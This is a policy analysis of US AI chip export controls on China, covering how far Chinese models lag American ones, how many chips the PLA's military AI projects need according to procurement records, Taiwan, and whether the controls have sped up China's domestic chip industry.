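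Tencent said that serving users and cloud revenue were unaffected for now, and Lau expects Chinese chips to take on more of the serving. Tencent has also begun to sell computing power to others, which helped its cloud business grow by 35%. It may be renting out chips while it cannot train its next model on time because those chips are poor at training, or because renting them out is more profitable than training another version of Hunyuan.

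Other companies report similar problems. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. Alibaba also expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as DeepSeek had to wait more than a year for the latest chips.

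Chinese companies already ration their chips. Beijing wants them to keep their H200s for training, and the higher prices of Huawei's cards and smuggled servers push the poorest buyers out of the market. Ho thinks start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent computing power from rivals like Alibaba and Tencent, which need the same chips for their own models.

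DeepSeek's technical papers are useful because they were written to explain engineering choices to other engineers, not to persuade investors or governments. The December 2025 report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its using less training computation than the leading closed models, and DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pre-training. Many of V3's design features also make the most of slow links between chips. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who sees this as strong evidence that DeepSeek did train on H800s, which have slower links than H100s. Engineers with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to design around slow links.

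### Signs that it matters less than it seems

Chinese companies also learned to use less computing power because of the shortage, as DeepSeek does with sparse attention. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits Chinese laboratories with methods that relate each token to the others with a tenth of the computation. He thinks they found these methods because they had too few chips for methods that need more computation.

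Chinese models are good enough for many customers. Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI, finds that models from Zhipu and Moonshot handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American models. American models are still better at the hardest tasks. A lag of several months therefore puts Chinese companies at less of a disadvantage in everyday office work than in research or advanced programming.

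Epoch AI's estimates of training computation show how little some Chinese models needed:

| Model | Released | Training operations | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

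Training DeepSeek-R1 took about a fifth as much computation as training GPT-4, which was released almost two years earlier, yet R1 scored far higher. Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much as R1 and scored about the same. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative. American agencies accuse DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models and say this let it understate its costs. Even so, the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how good it will be.

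Anthropic made the same point about its own models on 4 December 2026, when it published internal records of how they had improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capability (Kaplan 2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run exceeding that amount.

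The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that took more than 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably is too.

Kaplan's statement weakens one of McGuire's arguments for denial, that the best models need much larger training runs every year. If 10^26 operations are enough, a large Chinese company with a few tens of thousands of H200s has enough chips for the final run. Kaplan's statement is also hard to reconcile with the view of Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, that China cannot build more powerful models than America's without American chips.

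### Algorithms come from experiments

Supporters of denying China chips can reply that developing better algorithms also requires chips. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and produce artificial training data. On this view, an American company can train an excellent model cheaply because it has already spent heavily on research into how to do it. A Chinese company with the same chips for the final run, but a tenth as many for research, would have worse training methods.

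I would expect this to be the main way in which the shortage hurts, but ideas are easier to obtain than chips.

Methods spread between AI companies because engineers change jobs, companies publish papers, and anyone can study an open-weight model. CSIS reports that DeepSeek independently discovered some methods that American companies had kept secret, and that American companies are now adopting DeepSeek's methods. Testing a good method that someone else has found takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to find it.

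How much this helps China depends on how long American companies can keep their best methods secret. They may have found some important ones this year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted text from the company's own code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in Capabilities Index scores has not sped up nearly as much, and larger training runs could explain part of the change. But if secret methods explain most of it, Chinese companies will need time to rediscover them, and they have fewer chips to do it with.

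### How a shortage turns into a lag

A simple calculation shows how efficiency can make up for missing chips. Suppose a Chinese company has a tenth of its rival's computing power, and better algorithms make each chip six times as productive every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a rate of about sixfold. The company reaches its rival's present level of effective computing, meaning computing power multiplied by efficiency, after t years, where:

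- 6^t = 10
- t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months

The answer depends heavily on the rate. An older estimate from Epoch AI, which CSIS cites, was threefold a year.

| Rival's advantage in computing power | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if it rises sixfold | Lag if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |
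| 30 times | 37 months | 23 months | 18 months |

The rival keeps improving during those 15 months. If both companies improve at the same rate, the Chinese one stays 15 months behind.

The example also holds the number of chips constant. If both companies increased their training computation 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate for the largest runs, effective computing would grow about 25-fold a year (6 × 4.2) and the lag would fall below nine months. If the American company kept that pace while the Chinese one only doubled its computation each year, the lag would start at 11 months and reach 18 after two years. So a limit on new chips can widen the gap even if Chinese companies keep every chip they have.

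Chinese models have done better than the simple version predicts. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation as Kimi K2 Thinking, which implies a lag of 18 months at sixfold a year. Kimi roughly matched o3 about seven months after o3's release. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have had a more efficient design, learned from published American work or trained on the outputs of American models. The estimate of GPT-5's computation could also be too high, as Anthropic says outside estimates for its own models usually are.

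The calculation also assumes that both companies put the same share of their chips into the final run, but a Chinese company can catch up faster by concentrating its chips on one model, which leaves fewer for its customers and its research. It assumes that Chinese companies get better algorithms as quickly as American ones do, but a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent that. It leaves out how much work each chip actually does, although Meituan got only a fifth as much from its Chinese chips as DeepSeek got from its H800s. Equal effective computing also does not guarantee equally good models, since data and post-training matter too.

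### What to look for in 2027

According to several forecasts, the November 2026 rule will widen the gap. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. The gap could widen through 2027, according to Tao in a CNBC report. Lau, who is more hopeful about the longer term, told investors that the American restrictions would slow AI down but Chinese suppliers would catch up (财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026)).

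Any effect on quality will be hard to see in the first models of 2027, because data centres abroad can keep serving their Chinese customers without a licence until 17 February and companies will have trained those models mostly on the chips they had before then. It should be easier to see from the middle of the year.

The timing of Tencent's Hunyuan releases could give an earlier sign. Tencent released a major version about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). A wait of five or six months for the next one would support Lau's warning. A new version in January or February would not refute it, since Tencent could call a small improvement a major version.

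The Capabilities Index will be a better test over the whole year. A lag of more than nine months that lasted through new releases from several Chinese companies would be outside the range of the past two years. The difference in points should also grow, because the lag in months depends partly on how fast American models are improving. If the lag is still four or five months at the end of 2027, the rule will have had little effect on the quality of Chinese models, although it may have made them scarcer or more expensive to use.

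Even if the gap widens, that would not prove that the rule caused it. American companies have tightened their defences against distillation at the same time, and their own research may be speeding up. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, that would hide some of the rule's effect. A slowdown in the United States could do the same. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心.

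Comparing Chinese companies with each other would help separate these causes. Tencent, ByteDance and the start-ups rent a lot of computing power abroad, while iFlytek and China Telecom train on Chinese chips at home. If only the companies renting abroad slow down, the rule is the likely reason. If both groups slow down by about the same amount, a better explanation would be the loss of American models to learn from or a shortage of Chinese chips.

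## What the controls mean for China's armed forces

The 2018 Act behind the export controls lets the US government restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI in their weapons, command systems and logistics, and call this "intelligentised warfare", according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Most of the uses in the PLA's published purchase requests need at most a few dozen advanced chips, and China has far more than that. The controls make those chips slower and more expensive for the PLA to get. The controls could hold the PLA back much more by slowing the Chinese companies whose models it uses, but so far those companies are only months behind.

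### How many chips military AI needs

The table gives an example of each kind of use. The last is civilian, because the known military requests are all far smaller.

| Use | Example | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a robot or drone | Robot dog | One small Nvidia Jetson module |
| Analysing images and signals | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared signatures | 16 H100s |
| Planning | Decision-support system | Four RTX 6000 graphics cards |
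| Simulation | Airflow and structures | 24 A100s |
| Cyber operations | Password cracking | Four servers of A100s |
| Running a large general model | DeepSeek-R1 | Eight H20s |
| Training a large general model | Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | 50,000 Chinese chips |

Limits on data-centre chips hardly affect the chips in drones and robots, which China can make on older process nodes. These chips are small because the machine has to carry them and power them from a battery. The AI model can be small too if it only has to recognise a vehicle or follow a road. The PLA wanted Nvidia's Jetson module for a 33-pound robot dog, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour, Reuters reports. It presumably runs one of DeepSeek's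 smaller models or gets answers from a server over a radio link.

Models that find targets in satellite images also do one narrow job. Developers train them in data centres, but usually on a few chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a target detection system that it had trained on A100s. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the request for 16 H100s came from a PLA laboratory a month earlier. The laboratory planned to use the chips with two language models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters.

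The claims for planning systems are the hardest to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would need 48 hours. That would give the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short for what is normally called planning. The system assessed more than 200 scenarios a second, so an ordinary simulation program probably assessed most of them, rather than DeepSeek's model.

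Simulations of airflow or explosions usually need 64-bit numbers, which A100s handle well and Huawei's Ascends do not. This makes American chips harder to replace for these simulations than for most AI work, although China also builds its own supercomputer processors. Password cracking is much less demanding. In January 2024 a PLA cyber unit asked for A100 servers that could run hashcat, a program that tries huge numbers of guesses, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Each guess is independent, so cheaper graphics cards could share the work without fast links between them.

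Running a large general model mainly requires memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An H20 has 96 gigabytes, so seven would hold the parameters with only one gigabyte to spare, and three PLA requests were accordingly for at least eight. Giving 1,000 military units a server with eight H20s each would take 8,000 chips, about 0.5% of the number of H20s Nvidia legally sold in China. The smaller version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT has as much memory as an H20 and could be used instead.

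Training a large general model is the only task that takes tens of thousands of chips. The PLA has little reason to train one while it can use models that Chinese companies have already trained.

### What the procurement records show

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and several groups of researchers have collected them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied purchase records from before the first AI chip controls. It identified 97 individual AI chips, nearly all American designs, and found no orders for high-end Chinese ones.

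*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted help finding American ships and submarines, making deepfakes and choosing targets. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None was for a major weapon. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

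McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI chips and equipment between 2023 and 2026. Some military units also wanted to rent computing power. In July 2024, one asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s.

The largest count of named chips is in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the corporate data company WireScreen. It covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular AI chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of the A100 records may date from before October 2022, when the AI chip controls first covered that chip.

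The largest contract WireScreen found was for a cluster of 474 servers, which the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) ordered for 396 million yuan ($55 million). At an average of 835,000 yuan each, the servers could have contained AI chips, though some may have had none. If every server had eight A100s, the cluster would have had 3,792 chips, equivalent to about 1,200 H100s. That would be large for simulating weapons but small for training a leading language model.

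A published request proves that a unit wanted something, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked. WireScreen's records also include cases in which suppliers agreed to the PLA's terms, but these don't document delivery either. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The evidence is less direct than that, but his conclusion is probably right, because buyers kept naming the same chips for years and would have had little reason to do so if the chips never arrived.

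The totals could be too high or too low. A unit that fails to find a supplier may publish its request again, so one unmet need can appear twice. But the totals leave out secret purchases, and some of the visible ones are disguised, since military buyers often asked for servers from the approved Chinese brands Sugon or Inspur with Nvidia chips inside.

Studies of universities provide more recent evidence, but its connection to the military is looser. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS says the buyers' academic status obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. Yet its examples include a medical AI platform at a hospital run by Peking University, which has only indirect ties to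 the defence industry.

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an is a clearer case, because it does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The chips were for its management school, so they were probably not meant for weapons research. In January, its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts for access to eight-chip H200 servers. If each contract covered one server, the university rented 16 H200s for about what it later paid for two.

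### From Nvidia to Huawei, and to DeepSeek

The PLA now uses more Chinese hardware than CSET's early study found. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examined several hundred PLA tenders from 2025. He told Reuters that the military was increasingly using contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Reuters could not confirm this, but many of the documents that McFaul and Bresnick studied also require Chinese technology.

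Military researchers seem to be moving more slowly. For a 2025 investigation, Reuters looked at patent applications from the previous two years by NUDT and seven other universities known for defence research. It found 35 that mentioned A100s and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascends. The laboratories may have bought the A100s before the controls and kept using them.

The PLA prefers DeepSeek's models. Reuters found a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents within six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Others wanted it to command groups of drones, practise cyberattacks or support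 "psychological attack".

### Can the PLA always get enough chips?

Critics of the controls argue that an army needs so few chips that the controls cannot stop it from getting them. A rough calculation supports this argument. The four Nvidia chip models that WireScreen counted appear in 322 records. If each record were for 100 chips, the total would be about 15,000 H100-equivalents, or little more than 2% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

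The PLA can also rent AI chips instead of buying them. Its logistics force awarded the Chinese computing company Paratera a contract worth 20 million yuan for time on AI chips. At the rate Northwestern Polytechnical appears to have paid, that would rent about 210 H200s for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so customs officers have no military shipment to stop. The licence terms for H200s forbid remote military use, but no exporter would check how smuggled chips are used.

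Still, the controls have caused the PLA some trouble. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases of American hardware and had to advertise them again in another form. Other units lowered their specifications or bought through shell companies. Costello thinks the military took about a year to adapt. A year's delay is useful to the United States but hard to repeat once the buyers have found new suppliers.

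Nvidia goes further and says the PLA doesn't depend on its chips at all. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". He said advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. He had earlier told Reuters that reselling small numbers of old chips "doesn't enable anything new or raise any national security concern". Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

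Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips may fairly describe the systems that train leading models, but a small order can still be useful, because eight H20s can run DeepSeek-R1. "Millions to spare" is also an exaggeration, since Huawei will make only about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and its customers have to wait. But the government can give the PLA priority, and the PLA's known needs are small. Nvidia is probably right that China could equip most military systems with its own chips, but the records show that the PLA still wants American ones.

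The Chinese government has said very little about this. Its defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military AI. The Chinese embassy in Washington told The New York Times that China favoured cooperation and opposed turning technological and economic issues into weapons, which neither confirms nor denies the purchases. But Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree".

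### Slowing the companies that supply the models

Supporters of the controls can accept that the PLA will get its few thousand chips. Since 2022 the rules have covered China as a whole, and Morrison Foerster describes their aim as limiting the computing power Chinese companies need to build leading models for military and civilian use. CSET's early study had concluded that rules aimed at particular military buyers would probably not be enough.

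As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models. The PLA buys or downloads those models, so they argue that anything that slows the laboratories also slows the PLA. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks the laboratories are short of chips. In its November report, quoted in Stan (2026), *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, the commission calls China's gap in computing power "substantial" and attributes it largely to the controls.

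This argument is better than one that relies on stopping every shipment, but its strength depends on how far behind China's models are. A lag of four to eight months would matter little to an army that takes a year or more to put a new model into use. The PLA can also use older or foreign models. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the request for 16 H100s was presumably the one DeepSeek built on Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. iFlytek, one of the PLA's suppliers, already trains its models on Chinese chips.

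Chinese military writers do not treat chips as their main problem either. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers. The articles mostly discuss speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The main obstacles the paper identifies in them are scarce data, inadequate algorithms, officers who don't understand AI, and new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Military authors may avoid admitting a chip shortage in print, but scarce data is a believable obstacle because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and so has few recordings of real combat to train models on.

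A few months could matter most in cyber operations. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender hasn't repaired. If American models are ahead, defenders can use them to find flaws before attackers find them with Chinese models, provided the defenders install the repairs in time. The controls would also matter more if the PLA wanted to train a powerful model in secret, as Dario Amodei fears. That would take tens of thousands of chips. The PLA could hardly collect so many through small resellers, but it could take over a commercial data centre.

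### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's best chips in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. A war would probably destroy the factories or shut them down, since even undamaged ones need foreign parts, chemicals and engineers. Some critics of the controls argue that access to TSMC's chips therefore gives China a reason not to attack Taiwan. The more of that access the controls cut off, the less China has to lose from a war.

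The controls have not cut China off from TSMC, which can still make phone processors and many other chips for Chinese companies that are not on the Entity List. Foreign chips provide more than half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, and TSMC made nearly all of those chips. A war over Taiwan would end both supplies. Beijing would also have to consider the risk of defeat, sanctions and the loss of much of its seaborne trade. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, so access to chips is unlikely to determine whether it goes to war.

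The critics have a stronger point about relative losses. American companies buy far more of TSMC's AI chips than Chinese companies do, so losing the factories would hurt the United States more than China, and effective controls widen that difference. But the United States would keep the chips it already had, and TSMC's Arizona factory, Samsung and Intel could still make some new ones.

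## Whether the controls speed up China's own industry

Chinese chip companies have grown quickly since the first AI chip controls of October 2022, but their government had been subsidizing that growth since 2014. The controls have backfired only if China is more self-sufficient now than it would have been if the United States had kept selling. It probably is, because the controls brought Chinese suppliers customers that subsidies had failed to win. But the controls also left China with less computing power and weaker chips than it would have had under open trade.

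### What China was doing before the controls

The Chinese government issued a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). It set up a chip investment fund of 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion) that year and a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019. Its *Made in China 2025* plan called for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components by 2020 and 70% by 2025. China missed both targets for chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts domestic chips at about 30% of Chinese consumption in 2025.

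Some of the early investment in China's chip industry was wasted. Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up that planned a 128 billion yuan chip factory, collapsed without making a chip. Before the controls, Chinese companies that did have advanced products struggled to sell them, according to CSIS. A phone maker that could order processors from TSMC had little reason to help SMIC find the faults in its manufacturing.

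American pressure began to change this before 2022. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main business within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July in return for a large fine, but other Chinese manufacturers had seen how fast a company could lose its suppliers.

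The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, and Huawei lost legal access to TSMC in 2020. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, but it kept its research budget at about 142 billion yuan. Its new investment arm bought stakes in dozens of Chinese chip suppliers.

In January 2021, before the later controls, the market research firm IC Insights forecast that factories in China would supply 19.4% of the country's chip market in 2025, up from 15.9% in 2020. CSIS's figure of 30% is about ten points higher. That gap is only a rough indication of what those controls added, because the two figures may not cover the same chips and the forecast already reflected the shocks to ZTE and Huawei.

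Without any controls, Huawei would probably be stronger. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 for Huawei in 2019, on a process that used EUV lithography. If Huawei had kept its access to TSMC, its chips could now come from the same processes as Nvidia's. But SMIC would have had much more trouble winning Huawei's orders, and China would depend more on Taiwan to make its chips.

### Subsidies, orders and sales since 2022

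Beijing responded to the controls by increasing financial support for its chip industry. The Diplomat's *China Boosts Semiconductor Subsidies as US Tightens Restrictions* (2023) put existing chip subsidies at $150 billion or more and reported that the finance ministry had increased its tax break for chip research by 20%. In May 2024 the government set up a third investment fund with 344 billion yuan, as much as the first two together. The controls prompted some of this support, so industrial policy and the controls are not fully separate explanations for the industry's growth.

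The Chinese government also created demand for domestic chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete. Some local governments cut electricity bills for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work.

Orders can arrive suddenly, as they did for Cambricon. The United States put the company on the Entity List in December 2022, and its revenue was about 700 million yuan in both 2022 and 2023. In the first half of 2025 its revenue was 2.9 billion yuan, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. The chip-equipment maker Naura has grown more steadily.

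Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen sharply, though estimates differ on how far:

- Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that it was about 95% before the controls, as *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports.
- Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research put it at 55% in 2025, according to Kok and colleagues.
- The research firm IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).
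- TrendForce, which looks at AI servers, expects all foreign suppliers together to have 21% in 2026, down from 34% in 2025, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*.

For 2025, Wang's figure for Nvidia alone is far above TrendForce's for all foreign suppliers, so a fall calculated from two different firms' estimates means little. The estimates also probably miss most smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad are outside the Chinese market. Still, both IDC and TrendForce show Chinese suppliers gaining.

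American controls explain the fall in Nvidia's Chinese market share up to 2025 better than the fall since then. Washington has allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 since January 2026, but Beijing has refused to admit most of the chips, which has kept Nvidia's share down. Those who think the controls backfire can reply that Beijing would not have turned away such good chips if the controls had not already made it distrust the supply.

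### A larger share of how much computing power?

Huawei can gain market share even if China's total computing power hardly grows. Huawei's shipments rose by 86% to 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's fell by 44% to 678,000, according to IDC figures reported by Reuters and cited in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). IDC expects total AI chip shipments in China to rise by only 19% over the year.

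The table converts the two companies' shipments into computing power, using the speed of an H20 for each Nvidia chip and the average speed implied by Epoch AI's production estimates for that period for each Huawei chip.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 1,211,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei chips | 308,000 | 572,000 |
| Nvidia, H100-equivalents | 182,000 | 102,000 |
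| Huawei, H100-equivalents | 195,000 | 331,000 |
| Both, H100-equivalents | 377,000 | 433,000 |
| Huawei's share of the computing power | 52% | 76% |

Huawei's share rose by almost half, but the combined computing power that Huawei and Nvidia supplied rose by only 15%. The 15% is approximate, because IDC probably counts some Nvidia cards weaker than the H20, and any H200s would be much stronger. It also leaves out the other 758,000 chips shipped in the first half of 2026, most of them Chinese. But it shows how Huawei could overtake Nvidia in China while the country still had a severe shortage.

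Market share also doesn't show what buyers use the chips for. Li reported in July 2026 that Chinese suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market, while Nvidia still led in training the best models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

### What studies of cause and effect have found

Market data cannot show how much of this growth the controls caused. Economists try to estimate this by comparing companies affected by a control with similar unaffected companies, before and after it took effect.

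One of the best comparisons comes from an older rule. In 2006 the United States drafted restrictions on 77 categories of goods that the Chinese military could use, then dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. At the firms that had imported the controlled goods, spending on research and development rose by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to those goods, probably from a very low base.

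The patent data are good evidence that controls can push Chinese firms to do more research, but weaker evidence that the research succeeded, because a patent does not show that a factory can make the product. The comparison is also imperfect because officials decided which goods to drop partly by checking whether other countries sold them, so firms in the comparison group may have found substitutes more easily.

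Studies of the Entity List are closer to the present controls, but they disagree:

- Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, looked at companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022. Those that the United States put on the Entity List increased both R&D spending and patent applications.
- *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026) used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in R&D spending. Companies under the strictest licensing terms did get more financial support from the Chinese government.
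- Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, matched 182 sanctioned companies to patent records up to 2021. The companies filed fewer patents, and other inventors cited them less. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors.

The choice of companies and patents may explain part of the disagreement. A company can raise its raw count of applications by filing many minor patents, whereas Cao and colleagues count each invention once and adjust for citations. They do agree with Liu and colleagues about suppliers, finding that Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones filed slightly more patents. If that pattern holds for AI chips, toolmakers and memory makers would gain most from the controls, and the chip designers that lost access to TSMC would gain less.

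*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), found that Chinese companies under US restrictions lost American suppliers and took on new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that could still sell to them also earned more. The data count business relationships, so they cannot show whether the new Chinese parts were as good as the American ones or cost more.

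Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, suggest that the replacement parts were often not good enough. They work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government, and followed 149 companies on the Entity List. On average, these companies lost 58% of their revenue and 33% of their employees relative to similar companies. This implies that revenue per employee fell by more than a third, a sign of lower productivity. The damage also appeared sooner in electronics and computing than in other industries.

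But the average company in that sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan before it went onto the list, less than a thousandth of Huawei's, so the study is weak evidence about Huawei. Its data also cannot show whether a company moved its business to a new firm under another name, or whether its customers went to a Chinese rival. In either case, the company would shrink but the industry as a whole would not.

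The controls of October 2022 are harder to study with these methods because they cover the whole country, so there are no similar, unaffected Chinese companies to use for comparison. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, compares controlled products with uncontrolled ones, using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. It found that US chip exports to China fell by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year, with increases of 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan.

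The controls certainly sped up China's purchases of foreign chipmaking machines. Those machines help SMIC make more chips, but they do not make China independent. Many buyers also ordered early because they expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions, so some of these purchases would otherwise have come in later years. Bonnet and colleagues find that Chinese production capacity, if anything, grew, but they think long-standing industrial policy is the likely reason.

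The controls may also reduce what China learns from abroad. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields compared with other fields. Patent applications must describe how an invention works, so Chinese engineers have less to read when fewer are filed. But most of that knowledge is still available in patents filed elsewhere.

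### Does selling chips slow Huawei down?

The sales view assumes that an Nvidia sale takes an order from Huawei, but that depends on whether Huawei's output or Chinese demand limits Huawei's sales. Suppose Huawei can make 1.5 million Ascends with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, as Epoch AI estimates for 2026, and Nvidia offers Chinese companies one million H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent.

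| | Ascends sold | H200s sold | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No H200s on offer | 1,500,000 | 0 | 880,000 |
| Huawei's output is the limit | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,880,000 |
| Half of the H200s' computing power replaces Ascends | 650,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,380,000 |
| Demand is the limit | 0 | 880,000 | 880,000 |

If Huawei sells every chip it can make, Nvidia's H200s more than double China's new computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Huawei's share of the chips sold would fall from 100% to 60%, but only because the total would grow.

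If demand limits how many AI chips Chinese companies buy, the argument for selling them Nvidia's chips is right. The companies would want only 880,000 H100-equivalents and would prefer Nvidia's, so Huawei would sell none. The sales would add nothing to China's computing power and would severely damage Huawei, its leading chip designer.

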